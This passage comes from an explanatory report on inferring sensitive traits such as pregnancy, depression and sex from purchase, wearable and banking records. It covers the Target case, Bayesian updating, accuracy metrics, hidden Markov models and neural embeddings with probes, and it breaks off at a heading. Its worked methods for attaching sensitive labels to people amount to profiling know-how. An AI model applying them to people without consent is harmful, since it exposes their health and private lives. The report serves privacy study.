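# Inferring sensitive traits from sequences of user behaviour: methods, evidence, privacy and discrimination

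## What it means to infer a hidden trait from behaviour

Latent-state estimation means inferring something unobserved about a person from a record of what that person does. The record may include purchases, movements, app use, sensor readings or conversations with a chatbot, and the analyst may be trying to infer a pregnancy, an illness, a religion, a sexual orientation, an age or a name. The methods come from statistics and machine learning. They raise privacy questions because people hand over the record without disclosing what it implies, and often without knowing. Daniel Solove's *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026) cites an overview of 327 inference studies covering attributes such as gender, income, health, religion and politics.

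### The Target case

The best-known example is the American retailer Target, whose analysts used purchases to estimate which customers were pregnant. New York Times reporter Charles Duhigg described the method in February 2012 and again the next month in a radio interview, Fresh Air's *Habits* (2012). Target gave every shopper it could a guest ID number and linked it to past purchases, responses to emails and coupons, and information it had bought about address, likely income, marital status and home ownership. Women volunteered their due dates in Target's baby registry, so the analysts could look for purchases that distinguished customers they knew were pregnant from other shoppers.

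One analyst noticed that women who suddenly started buying a lot of unscented lotion might be pregnant. If they then added vitamins and supplements such as zinc or magnesium, they were probably in the second trimester. Later, women bought washcloths, cotton balls and hand sanitizer for the first time. Duhigg reports that purchases of about 25 products, taken together, placed the due date within a two-week window.

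Target wanted to know customers' due dates because shopping habits are usually hard to change but become easier to change around a birth. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes Target's statistician as saying that identifying women in the second trimester gave "a good chance we could capture them for years". It also points out that Target used data from one group of people to predict something about a woman outside that group. A customer who declined to join the baby registry could still receive a score, because other women had joined.

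Some of this is on record. Andrew Pole, a senior manager at Target, gave a conference talk titled *How Target Gets the Most out of Its Guest Data* in October 2010, more than a year before Duhigg's article. According to Abbott Analytics' *Predictive Analytics World Had the Target Story First* (2012), Pole described a model that estimates a woman's due date and said it added 30% to the number of women Target knew or suspected were pregnant. That figure doesn't show how many of the additional women were in fact pregnant.

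The best-known part of the story has weaker support. A father complained to a Target manager that his teenage daughter was receiving coupons for baby products, then apologised after learning that she was pregnant. Eric Siegel, who founded the conference and had pointed Duhigg to Pole's talk, calls the link between those coupons and the model unsubstantiated. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reports that Siegel also doubts the story because Target scattered baby products among unrelated offers so that customers would not notice, and such a mailing should not have alarmed the father either. The daughter may simply have been placed in the wrong marketing segment.

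Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, reports a different explanation for the scattered offers from the data analyst Kaiser Fung, which is that Target mixed its coupons because it knew that many of the women receiving them were not pregnant. Nobody tells a newspaper about an irrelevant coupon, so only the correct predictions become anecdotes. On this evidence it is safe to say that Target built a pregnancy model and found it worth using, but how often the model was right is unknown.

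### Observations, states and traits

A behavioural sequence is the time-ordered record of one person's actions or sensor readings. Each entry, such as a customer's purchase of a bottle of lotion on 4 March, is an observation. A hidden trait such as pregnancy has no entry of its own, so the analyst has to estimate it from the entries that do appear. *Privacy-Protecting Techniques for Behavioral Biometric Data* (Hanisch, Arias-Cabarcos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recording of someone's walk, which may have no field for injury even though a limp in the motion data implies one.

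The estimate takes the form of a probability. Suppose that 2% of a shop's female customers are pregnant at any one time. For a customer about whom the shop knows nothing else, 2% is the prior, the probability before her behaviour comes into account. Suppose also that 30% of pregnant customers buy unscented lotion in a given month, against 5% of the rest. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the posterior for a customer who bought some:

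P(pregnant | lotion) = (0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.006 / 0.055 ≈ 0.11

One purchase has raised the probability more than fivefold, but she is still very probably not pregnant because the prior was low. Raising the posterior above a half takes several such purchases, or one that customers who aren't pregnant almost never make.

Pregnancy is a latent state, an unobserved condition that can change over time and shapes behaviour while it lasts. Analysts usually treat ethnicity as a latent trait, which they assume is fixed for the length of the record. This is a modelling choice, and the same condition can be treated as either a state or a trait. Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained a model on Apple Watch and iPhone data from about 162,000 volunteers and tested it on both kinds of target. They estimated diabetes once as a trait, defined by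 a survey question about past diagnosis, and once as a state, defined by laboratory blood tests. They estimated depression only as a trait, because participants reported whether they had *ever* been diagnosed, and someone who answered yes could have been well in the week of the recording.

Whether the target is a trait or a state determines which evidence counts. If it is a trait that doesn't change, every entry is relevant, however old, and a longer record generally gives a better estimate. Old entries are less reliable for inferring a state, because they may reflect a condition that has since ended. Lotion bought two years ago, for example, is poor evidence of pregnancy today. To infer a state, the analyst has to look for a departure from the customer's own past behaviour, which is why Duhigg's account focuses on women who *suddenly* began to buy something. The analyst also has to allow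 for the state to begin and end, as hidden Markov models do by giving each such change a probability.

An estimate of a state also goes out of date, and people can suffer when nobody withdraws it. In the BBC's *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss*, Sammi Claxon recalls that baby-related adverts appeared after she searched about pregnancy and continued after she miscarried. Rhiannon Lawson, whose son was stillborn at 22 weeks, kept receiving milestone notifications from pregnancy apps. Hayley Dawe, who lost twins, was still seeing baby-related adverts three weeks after marking them as spam. These are individual accounts, and an advert can persist for reasons unrelated to a model, such as an advertiser's old mailing list. But a company that stores a state as though it were a trait can be expected to make this kind of mistake.

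### Attributes, identities and training data

Target already knew its customers, at least by guest ID number, but lacked one fact about them. Attribute inference means estimating such an undisclosed fact from other data about the person. Re-identification means linking a record with no name on it to a particular person. Hanisch and colleagues trace both concepts to statistical disclosure control, the field concerned with publishing data about individuals safely, which calls them attribute disclosure and identity disclosure.

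Identifying a person and inferring their attributes can each happen without the other. A bank can recognise a customer by her typing rhythm without learning anything about her health. A shop can conclude that guest 48213 is probably pregnant without knowing her name. Some records allow both. For example, the way a person walks can identify them and also reveals their age, gender and physical condition. Deleting the names from a dataset therefore does not stop attribute inference, and it may not stop re-identification either.

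Membership inference is the attempt to find out, from a trained model's outputs, whether a particular person's record was in its training set.

### Sensitive and protected attributes

An attribute is sensitive, in the broad sense, if its exposure can harm the person, whether or not any law lists it. The law uses two shorter lists for different purposes. Data-protection law governs how information is handled, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of it. Discrimination law prohibits employers, landlords, shops and others from treating people less favourably because of protected characteristics.

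Ethnicity is both a special category of data under the GDPR and a protected ground under the EU's non-discrimination directives. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) notes that religion and disability are also covered by both, with disability treated as health data under data-protection law. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), a Dutch analysis of the tension between the two fields, observes that political opinions and trade-union membership are special categories under the GDPR but are not protected by the directives. The directives do protect age and sex, which are not special categories under the GDPR.

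Income is on neither list, but it is still sensitive because its exposure can hurt someone, for instance when a seller learns how much a customer could be made to pay. A company that infers income from behaviour must follow the GDPR's general rules on personal data, but not the stricter rules for special categories, and treating poorer people worse is not in itself discrimination under the directives.

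The two fields can also conflict. The Dutch analysis gives the example of an organisation that uses an AI system to select job applicants and wants to check whether the system disadvantages some ethnic groups. For this check, the organisation needs data on the applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR in principle forbids it to process.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Studies of inference measure success in several ways, and the same model can look excellent or poor depending on the measure. Suppose a shop scores 10,000 female customers, of whom 200 are pregnant, and flags everyone whose score is above a threshold.

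| | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 360 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,440 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged customers who are pregnant, here 140 of 500, or 28%. Recall is the share of pregnant customers whom the model flags, here 140 of 200, or 70%. A lower threshold would catch more of the 200, but usually a larger share of the flagged customers would not be pregnant, so recall tends to rise as precision falls. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that sits closer to the smaller number. Here it is 2 × 0.28 × 0.70 / (0.28 + 0.70) = 0.40.

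Plain accuracy, the share of all customers whom the model classifies correctly, is 95.8%, but a model that flagged nobody would score 98%. The weighted F1 score has a similar weakness. It averages the F1 scores for the pregnant and non-pregnant groups, weighted by group size. Because 98% of customers are not pregnant, the result is about 0.97, even though nearly three in four flagged women are not pregnant.

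AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the attribute than to a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Erturk and colleagues reached 0.864 for pregnancy from a week of measures such as steps, heart rate and walking speed, and 0.921 when they added data from the watch's optical pulse sensor. Simple weekly averages, together with age, sex and body mass index, reached 0.804, so much of the signal was available without an elaborate model. For sex, a trait, the behavioural model scored 0.999, but this somewhat overstates the method's performance because some of the input measures come from algorithms that use the wearer's age and sex.

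Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) tested how well personal traits can be inferred from purchases, the kind of data Target used. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, they used simple models on a limited sample of American consumers and obtained AUROCs above 0.9 for gender and above 0.8 for diabetes.

AUROC does not account for the base rate, the share of the population that has the attribute. If the model in the table were applied to 10,000 customers of whom 2,000 are pregnant, with the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would rise from 28% to about 83%, but its AUROC would not change. A model can therefore have a high AUROC for a rare condition even when most of the people it flags do not have that condition.

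Whether that is a problem depends on how the holder uses the list. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* describes an advertising rule under which people who visit more than ten furniture websites a week have a 0.4% chance of clicking on an advert for chairs. The rule is wrong about 996 people in every 1,000, yet according to the same work it can still improve the return on investment by 400%. A wasted advert costs almost nothing, but the same error rate would be indefensible in a decision to refuse a loan or open an investigation.

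### Who holds the records, and for what

Target was not unusual in predicting its customers' habits. In an interview with the publisher Penguin Random House, Duhigg said that almost every major retailer had a department for this, and his examples outside retail included Bank of America, Capital One, Fidelity Investments and the US Postal Service. Phone and watch makers, app developers and social media companies hold records at least as detailed.

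Most of the estimates these organisations make are routine. A bank looks for signs that someone other than the account holder is using an account, and Hanisch and colleagues note that financial companies already sell and use products that detect fraud from unusual behaviour. A phone company estimates which subscribers are about to leave, which marketers call churn, so that it can offer them a discount first. Lenders estimate whether a borrower is likely to default. In health care, motion sensors can raise an alarm when an elderly person falls, and Erturk and colleagues aim to use wearable data to detect illness early. Their model identified weeks of respiratory infection with an AUROC of 0.749, or 0.763 with the pulse sensor added.

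A customer might welcome any of these uses, but they are technically hard to separate from uses she would object to. Erturk and colleagues trained their behavioural model once, without specifying which conditions it should detect. The model reduces a week of a wearer's data to a list of numbers. They then fitted a separate simple linear model to these lists to estimate each of infection, injury, pregnancy and antidepressant use. A company that built such a system to warn customers of infections would need little more than a set of labelled examples to start estimating which customers are pregnant.

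## How evidence about a hidden state builds up over time

One purchase of unscented lotion raised the shop's estimate that a customer was pregnant from 2% to 11%. Most behavioural records hold hundreds of entries, and they are informative because an analyst can combine many weak signals. How these signals combine depends on whether the analyst is estimating a fixed trait or a state that can change.

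### Adding up evidence about a fixed trait

Suppose 2% of a shop's customers have a trait that doesn't change. Each week, a customer with the trait produces a certain signal, such as a purchase from a particular aisle, with probability 0.30, and a customer without it does so with probability 0.10. Suppose also that the weeks are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether a customer has the trait, their purchases in one week don't help us predict their purchases in another.

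The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that the customer has the trait divided by the probability that she doesn't. A prior of 2% is odds of 1 to 49. Each week's observation multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability of that observation if she has the trait divided by its probability if she doesn't. A week with the signal multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.10 = 3. A week without it multiplies them by 0.70/0.90 = 7/9, so it is weaker evidence, and it counts against the trait.

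If a customer shows the signal in five weeks out of eight, the result is:

odds = (1/49) × 3⁵ × (7/9)³ = (1/49) × (343/3) = 7/3

Odds of 7 to 3 correspond to a posterior probability of 70%. The order of the weeks does not affect the result, because the trait was either present the whole time or absent the whole time.

This customer is unusual, however. Only about 6% of people with the trait would show the signal in five or more weeks out of eight. To find out how long a typical case takes, the analyst works with the logarithm of the odds, so that evidence adds instead of multiplying. In natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A week with the signal adds 1.099 nats and a week without it subtracts 0.251, so a customer with the trait gains on average:

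0.30 × 1.099 − 0.70 × 0.251 ≈ 0.154 nats a week

The log odds for a customer with the trait start at −ln 49, which is 3.89 nats below even odds, and typically take about 25 weeks to reach even odds. For a customer without the trait, the log odds drift down by 0.116 nats a week.

The table applies this to 10,000 customers, 200 of whom have the trait, and gives the expected number with a posterior above 50%.

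| Length of record | Weeks with the signal needed to pass 50% | With the trait, above 50% (of 200) | Without the trait, above 50% (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| 25 weeks | 8 | 98 | 22 |
| 52 weeks | 13 | 165 | 15 |
| 104 weeks | 23 | 194 | 2 |

The shop would misclassify 192 customers after eight weeks, but only eight after two years. Nearly all of the 192 would be people with the trait whom it missed. The signal doesn't get stronger over the two years, and it is still absent in most weeks for a person with the trait.

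If the shop also tracks a second kind of purchase with the same two probabilities, and the two signals are conditionally independent, the evidence doubles to about 0.307 nats a week, and the typical customer with the trait reaches even odds in about 13 weeks. Someone who shows each signal in five weeks out of eight has a posterior probability of 99.6%, because each signal multiplies the odds by 343/3.

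That figure is badly wrong if the second signal is a copy of the first. Suppose the shop logs each purchase at the till and again in its loyalty app. The second log adds no information, so the correct posterior is still 70%, but an analyst who treats the logs as independent will calculate 99.6%.

### How quickly errors fall, and what correlation does

In general, if the analyst fixes the share of people without the trait who may be flagged by mistake, and the observations are conditionally independent, the probability of missing someone who has the trait falls roughly exponentially with the number of observations. Sung, Tong and Poor credit this result to the statistician Charles Stein in *Neyman-Pearson Detection of Gauss-Markov Signals in Noise*. The rate is the Kullback–Leibler information, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the shop it equals the 0.116 nats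 a week that people without the trait lose on average, so in a long record the probability of a miss halves about every six weeks.

The error probability often still falls exponentially when observations depend on one another, but at a different rate. *High-Rate Vector Quantization for the Neyman-Pearson Detection of Correlated Processes* (2010) derives this rate as the long-run average evidence per observation, under conditions that many models with hidden states meet.

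Sung and colleagues worked out how correlation affects the rate at which errors fall when an analyst must decide whether a series of noisy readings contains a fluctuating signal or only noise. When the signal is at least as strong as the noise, errors fall more slowly the more closely successive values of the signal resemble each other. Mild correlation has little effect, but the rate drops sharply as correlation becomes nearly perfect. At perfect correlation, misses fall only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of readings, so halving them takes four times as much data. This is because the signal keeps a single value for the whole record, and if that value is close to zero, further readings do little to reveal it. When the signal is weaker than the noise, some correlation helps, because averaging neighbouring readings cancels noise while preserving the signal.

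Purchases aren't Gaussian signals, so these exact results don't apply to them, but repetition causes a similar problem. A customer who likes lotion buys it every month whether or not she is pregnant, so her tenth bottle adds little evidence. An analyst who treats each bottle as new evidence will end up far too confident.

Different measurements taken at the same moment can also carry overlapping information. *Exploratory Hidden Markov Factor Models for Longitudinal Mobile Health Data* (Ge, An and colleagues, 2022) analyses 23 smartwatch measures of heart rhythm and activity, many of them closely related, from people recovering from trauma. Analysts commonly treat such measures as independent once the hidden state is given. In simulations, the paper's model, which accounts for the relationships between measures, put about 0.2% of observations in the wrong state, and a version that assumed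 independence did worse in every setting tested. The simulated data came from a model of the same form, so the 0.2% error rate reflects ideal conditions.

### When the condition can begin or end

To estimate a state, the analyst also needs a model of how it changes. The standard choice is the hidden Markov model (HMM), which Leonard Baum and colleagues developed at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton in the 1960s. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, illustrate it with a climatologist in the year 2799 who has lost the weather records for one Baltimore summer but has a diary of how many ice creams a man ate each day. She uses the diary to work out which days were hot. The weather is the hidden state, and the daily ice cream counts are the observations.

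An HMM consists of:

- an initial distribution, π, which gives the probability of each state at the start of the record
- a transition matrix, A, whose entry a(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j between one time step and the next
- observation probabilities, B, where b(j, o) is the probability of observing o when the state is j.

The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and that each observation depends only on the state at that moment. Pregnancy breaks the first assumption, since the chance that it ends next week depends on how long it has lasted. An analyst can reduce the problem by giving each trimester its own state.

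The forward algorithm updates the estimate of the hidden state each time an observation arrives. In this section, p(t, j) is the probability of state j at time t, given everything observed up to then.

1. Predict. Move the last estimate forward with the transition matrix: q(t, j) = Σᵢ p(t−1, i) × a(i, j).
2. Weight by likelihood. Multiply each prediction by the probability of the new observation o in that state: w(t, j) = q(t, j) × b(j, o).
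3. Normalise. Divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1: p(t, j) = w(t, j) / Σₖ w(t, k).

The first step allows for change in the hidden state, and the second and third apply Bayes' rule, as in the lotion example. At the first observation, π replaces the prediction. The procedure also takes little computation. A year of weekly data with two states allows 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, sequences of states. The forward algorithm accounts for all of them without listing them, and the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the record.

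Now suppose the shop's customers can enter the state. Each week, someone outside it has a 0.5% chance of entering, and nobody leaves. The signal has the same probabilities as before, 0.30 and 0.10. The shop's estimate for one customer is 2%, and she then shows the signal three weeks in a row.

| Week | Predicted | Weight, in the state (× 0.30) | Weight, not in the state (× 0.10) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
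| 1 | 2.49% | 0.00747 | 0.09751 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 7.58% | 0.02274 | 0.09242 | 19.7% |
| 3 | 20.15% | 0.06044 | 0.07985 | 43.1% |

For a fixed trait, the same three signals would give a posterior probability of 36%. The difference is small here because the record is short, but it grows to a hundredfold if 20 weeks without the signal come first. Under the trait model, those weeks are strong evidence that the customer doesn't have the trait, and the three signals raise the probability to only 0.4%. Under the state model, those weeks show little except that she hadn't entered the state earlier, and the probability after the three signals is 41%. The record is the same under both models, so the difference comes from the analyst's assumption about whether the condition can begin during it.

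Assuming that nobody leaves the state is tolerable for a few weeks, but over a year it would put about a quarter of all customers in the state. A model for long records also needs a probability of leaving. When customers can leave, old entries become less informative about their current state, and a longer history eventually stops reducing the error.

Some conditions, such as tiredness, fit a continuous scale better than a short list of states. The Kalman filter follows the same cycle of prediction and correction but tracks a mean and a variance instead of a list of probabilities. It is exact when the state changes linearly and both the changes and the measurement noise are Gaussian. A particle filter handles other cases by simulating thousands of possible values, weighting each by how well it fits the new observation, and resampling so that values with higher weights tend to be copied more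 often. Transformer and state-space networks learn from data what to carry forward from a person's history.

### What later data reveal about earlier weeks

The forward algorithm estimates the current state from the observations so far. Smoothing uses the whole record to estimate an earlier state, including what was observed afterwards. It adds a second pass, from the end of the record to the beginning, which calculates for each week the probability of all later observations given each possible state in that week. Multiplying this by the forward estimate and normalising gives the smoothed probability of each state.

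In the example, the estimated probability that the customer was in the state was 7% at the end of the first week. After the second and third signals, the smoothed probability that she was already in the state that week is 40%, because the later signals are also evidence about the first week.

This matters for privacy because a record can become more revealing after it is collected. A customer who starts buying newborn nappies in June was probably pregnant in March, even if her purchases in March gave no sign of it. A shop that wants to send coupons at the right moment must rely on forward estimates, but anyone who obtains an old record can use smoothing.

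A related procedure, the Viterbi algorithm, returns the single most probable sequence of states. After three signals, that sequence has the customer outside the state in all three weeks, with a probability of 57%. After a fourth signal, the most probable sequence has her in the state from the first week on, which reverses the estimate for all three earlier weeks. An organisation that stores only the most probable sequence cannot tell how close in probability the alternatives were.

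### Learning the probabilities without labels

So far the probabilities have been given. If the analyst knows the state for some stretch of the record, she can estimate them by counting, for instance by dividing the number of hot days with three ice creams by the number of hot days. Most organisations have behaviour in bulk and almost no labels. The Baum–Welch algorithm fits an HMM in that situation. It begins with a guess at the transition and observation probabilities and then alternates between two steps:

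- Using the current guess, run the forward and backward passes to compute the probability of each state, and of each move between states, at every point in the record.
- Treat those probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimate the model from them.

The new a(i, j) is the expected number of steps from i to j divided by the expected number of steps that begin in i. The new b(j, o) is the expected number of times that o occurs in state j divided by the expected time in j. The customer with three signals has smoothed probabilities of 40%, 42% and 43%, so she adds about 1.25 weeks to the expected time in the state and 1.75 weeks to the expected time outside it. The analyst uses the totals over all customers to calculate the next estimates, then repeats both calculations until the estimates barely change.

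The algorithm climbs to a nearby peak in how well the model fits, but there may be a higher peak elsewhere. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the starting values are very important in practice. To deal with this, Ge and colleagues ran their algorithm from several random starts and kept the best fit.

Irregular timing also complicates inference. A watch records nothing while its owner isn't wearing it, and shoppers don't visit at fixed intervals. Ge and colleagues therefore used a continuous-time HMM, in which the chance that the state has changed depends on the time since the last observation.

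### How an unnamed state gets a sensitive name

Baum–Welch produces numbered states without names. If the analyst swaps the labels "1" and "2" along with all their probabilities, the model fits equally well. The algorithm finds whichever division best accounts for the observations, even if it doesn't match the condition the analyst wants to detect. A two-state model of shopping could easily end up separating the weeks before Christmas from the rest of the year. The analyst therefore needs information from outside the model to interpret the states.

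An analyst can interpret the states by reading their profiles. Ge and colleagues fitted their model to 258 trauma survivors with at least 50 observations each, and standard selection criteria supported using three states. Average heart rate, heart-rate variability and a related measure, deceleration capacity, all decreased from state 1 to state 3. Earlier research links low heart-rate variability and low deceleration capacity to higher mortality, and participants were also less active in state 3. The researchers concluded that state 1 was the healthiest and state 3 the least healthy. Some measures of how unpredictable the heartbeat was suggested a different interpretation, but the researchers gave these less weight because earlier studies had found no simple relationship between such measures and health.

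They then checked the names against participants' answers to short symptom surveys on the same days, which the model had not used. State 1 had the mildest average symptoms throughout and state 3 the most severe, which is good support for the two ends of the ranking. State 2's place in the ranking is less clear, because states 1 and 2 did not differ significantly in anxiety or in re-experiencing the trauma, and only states 1 and 3 differed significantly in depression. The name "less healthy" therefore holds for the average of many days in a state, but is much less informative about one person on one day.

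A few labelled users can do the same work. Suppose a retailer fits an HMM to all its customers and finds that 3% of them are currently in state 4. It then looks up the women in its baby registry who are known to be pregnant, and finds 80% of them in state 4. If 2% of all customers are pregnant, and the registered women behave like other pregnant customers, the chance that someone in state 4 is pregnant is:

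0.02 × 0.80 / 0.03 ≈ 53%

The registry may contain only a few dozen women, but the retailer can now attach a probability of pregnancy to every customer in state 4. It can also do this for years of stored estimates. The label is still rough, because nearly half of the customers in that state aren't pregnant, and women who join a registry may well shop differently from those who don't.

### Five viewing states at Netflix

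In *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes*, Lan, Kallus and Chou (2026) examined whether a new recommendation system at Netflix worked better for users in some hidden states than in others. Their experiment covered about 24 million users. They fitted an HMM to 180 days of earlier viewing by 10% of these users and applied it to the rest.

The model's observations for each day are whether the user watched anything, what kind of viewing it was (starting a title, continuing, finishing, starting and finishing, or rewatching) and for how long. People differ greatly in how much they watch, and a simple HMM might just sort them into heavy and light viewers. Lan and colleagues avoid this by giving each user a baseline. For daily activity the formula is:

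log odds of watching = user's baseline + effect of the state + effect of the weekday

A state that adds 1 to the log odds raises the chance of watching from 20% to 40% for a light viewer, and from 80% to 92% for a heavy one. Each user also has a baseline for the kind and length of viewing, so the state captures a departure from the user's own habits, like the sudden lotion purchases at Target. With a baseline, a customer who has always bought lotion would not show such a departure just by buying it as usual.

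The researchers chose the number of states by judgement. They fitted models with two to seven states to 120,000 accounts and measured how well each model predicted later days for 60,000 others. Going from four states to five raised the log-likelihood per observed day by 0.00721. A sixth state added only 0.00178 and a seventh 0.00197, so they used five. That choice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that viewers really have five states, and the paper's formal guarantees assume that the number is correct.

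Lan and colleagues named the states from their profiles: mostly inactive, low-activity, rewatch-heavy, continuation-heavy and broad-engagement. The new system increased a measure of active days in the last two states under all three variants they tested, but there was little evidence of benefit in the other three states. They describe the states both as temporary contexts and as users' "moods", but their only evidence of mood is viewing behaviour. They had nothing comparable to the symptom surveys in the trauma study.

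Their simulations also show that treating an estimated state as a fact biases the estimated effects. They simulated three equally common states with true effects of −1, 0 and 1, and assigned everyone to their most probable state, which was correct 80% of the time. The estimated effects shrank towards −0.7, 0 and 0.7, and a larger sample did not correct the bias. Using each person's probabilities for all three states, and allowing for the overlap between states, removed it.

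### Depression and a phone's accelerometer

Estimating an illness is harder, as *Monitoring Depression in Bipolar Disorder using Circadian Measures from Smartphone Accelerometers* (Carr, Andreotti and colleagues, 2020) shows. Participants with bipolar disorder received a phone that continuously recorded movement. Each week, they filled in a questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27, and a score above 10 counted as depression. The data covered 52 people and 2,105 labelled weeks.

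This HMM had two hidden states, "active" and "inactive", and did not model depression directly. The probability of switching between them varied over a 24-hour cycle, so that the model could follow each person's daily rhythm. The researchers used the fitted model to derive weekly measures, such as the regularity of the daily cycle and the length and timing of the longest inactive period, which they used as an estimate of sleep. Because activity and sleep vary so much between individuals, they then trained a separate regression for each of 43 participants to predict the questionnaire score from these and simpler movement measures. This variation also makes it possible to use HMMs to identify people.

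In the first test, the researchers left out one week at a time and trained on all the others. Average accuracy was 84%, and the models caught 48% of depressed weeks. Prediction was easier than it would be in real monitoring, because the training data included weeks after the one being predicted. In the second, more realistic test, the researchers trained on the first two-thirds of each person's record and tested on the final third. Accuracy fell to 72%, and the models caught only 14% of depressed weeks.

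An accuracy of 72% is also less impressive than it seems. Of the labelled weeks with enough movement data, 1,095 were classed as not depressed and 434 as depressed, so a rule that never predicted depression would have been right 72% of the time. The comparison is rough because the study averages accuracy over participants, but it gives little reason to think the models could have warned anyone.

The HMM contributed little. Without its measures, recall was 41% in the first test and 13% in the second. Carr and colleagues point out that sleep times are hard to estimate because people don't carry their phones while asleep, and that some participants were depressed too rarely to provide enough training examples. For those participants, a longer movement record would help only if it included more depressed weeks labelled by a questionnaire.

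## How trained sequence models turn a history into a profile

In a hidden Markov model, the analyst decides in advance which observations to use and how many states to allow. Banks, shops and device makers have begun to leave most of this to neural networks, which they train on the unlabelled records of up to millions of people. Labels, which ran short in the depression study, come in only at the end. The work has four steps:

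1. Convert each person's events into tokens, the units a network takes as input.
2. Train the network on a task that needs no labels.
3. Use it to compress each history into an embedding, a list of numbers.
4. Fit a probe, a small classifier that estimates one attribute from the embedding.

### From events to tokens

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the financial company Revolut, trained on 24 billion events from 26 million user records in 111 countries, covering 25 months between 2023 and 2025. The events include payments, trades, movements through the app and messages from the company.

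PRAGMA represents each field of an event by a key, a value and a time. There are only about 60 keys, such as "amount" or "channel". The value of an amount is a percentile bucket, which gives the payment's approximate rank among all payments instead of the exact sum. A merchant category is a single token, and free text is split into word fragments. A language model could read the same record as plain text, but each field name would then take up several tokens, and splitting numbers into digits would obscure their size.

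Time enters in two ways. The hour, the weekday and the day of the month let the network pick up routines such as a monthly salary. The model also measures how long before the latest event in the record each event took place, on a compressed scale:

position = 8 × ln(1 + t/8), where t is in seconds

An event an hour before the latest one is at position 49, one a day before is at 74 and one a year before is at 121. The scale therefore distinguishes the times of recent events more precisely than those of old ones. Revolut adds a short profile that includes the customer's plan, region and balance band, and the dates of milestones such as the first top-up. If a customer has more than 6,500 events, the model uses the most recent 6,500.

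### Three training tasks that need no labels

PRAGMA's training hides 15% of individual tokens, 10% of whole events and all the values of 10% of the keys, and the network learns to predict what is missing from the rest of the record. For example, the network may have to predict a missing Saturday payment. Customers with small children spend their Saturdays differently from others, so a network whose internal numbers reflect that difference will make fewer errors, even though no field in the record mentions children. The Baum–Welch algorithm likewise finds hidden states because they help to account for the observations.

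A second task is to predict the next event. *EventGPT* (Burakov, 2026) trained a model this way on a public dataset of 100,224 bank clients, with 38.8 million transactions and 66.3 million location records. One part of the network turns each event into a vector. A second part reads these vectors in order and produces a hidden state after each event, and a third predicts the next event from that state. Training took about two hours on a single graphics processor, so the method is not limited to large companies.

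This kind of model can estimate some things without any labels. Burakov used it to score how likely clients were to make a certain type of transaction for the first time in the coming month. The AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.92 for five types chosen by hand, and the median over 74 types was about 0.83. A conventional classifier with 114 hand-made features needed roughly 50 to 400 labelled positive cases to do as well on the five. The dataset replaces all transaction types with codes, so nobody outside the bank can tell whether any of them is sensitive. But a bank knows what its own codes mean, and could use the same kind of model to estimate how likely a client is to make a first payment to a fertility clinic.

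The third task is to match two periods from the same person's record, and Apple's researchers used it for the wearable model introduced earlier. Erturk and colleagues took two weeks from each participant in a batch, randomly dropped some of the hours, and trained the network to give the two weeks similar embeddings while keeping other people's weeks apart. For week a and its partner b, the loss is:

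loss = −ln( exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(a, bⱼ)/τ) )

Here s is the similarity of two embeddings, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the candidate partners in the batch, including the right one. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right partner, so the loss is small when the two weeks resemble each other much more than they resemble anyone else's weeks.

Training on this task favours traits that differ between people and persist from week to week, such as sex, age and manner of walking. The researchers did not need to label anyone's sex for that information to become useful in training. The same training also makes the embedding suitable for recognising individuals.

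### How an embedding differs from an HMM's posterior

An HMM's posterior and an embedding both summarise a history, but only the posterior's individual numbers have a stated meaning. A posterior of 43% for state 2 means that state 2 has a 43% probability under the model's assumptions. Apple's embedding has 256 numbers, and an analyst could mix them by any reversible linear transformation without losing information, just as the labels "1" and "2" in an HMM can be swapped.

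The probe supplies the meaning. In its usual form it is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence on the log-odds scale:

log odds of the attribute = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₅₆z₂₅₆

The z's are the numbers in the embedding, and the analyst estimates b and the w's from people whose attribute is known. The retailer in the earlier example did something similar when it looked up which HMM state its registered pregnant customers were in. But a posterior over five states has only four independent numbers, so it can separate people only by differences that those states capture. An embedding with hundreds of numbers can hold information about many attributes at once, and each probe combines those numbers differently.

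The probe's apparent posterior probability depends on how common the trait is in the labelled sample. If half the people in that sample are pregnant, the probe's probabilities will suit a population in which half are pregnant, unless the analyst corrects for the true base rate.

EventGPT's hidden state most closely resembles the forward algorithm's estimate. It uses only past events, and the model's next prediction depends on the past only through it. Revolut's and Apple's networks combine information from both directions within a record, which is more like smoothing.

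Burakov also compared EventGPT with a much simpler predictor, a Markov chain that estimates the next type of event from recent ones and scales the result by how active the client has been. EventGPT did better on 48 of the 74 kinds of transaction and worse on seven, with a median advantage of 0.042 in AUROC. The chain has no hidden state, so an HMM might have come closer to EventGPT's performance. The modest gap suggests that much of the information the network uses is simply what clients did recently and how active they were.

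### What Revolut's results show

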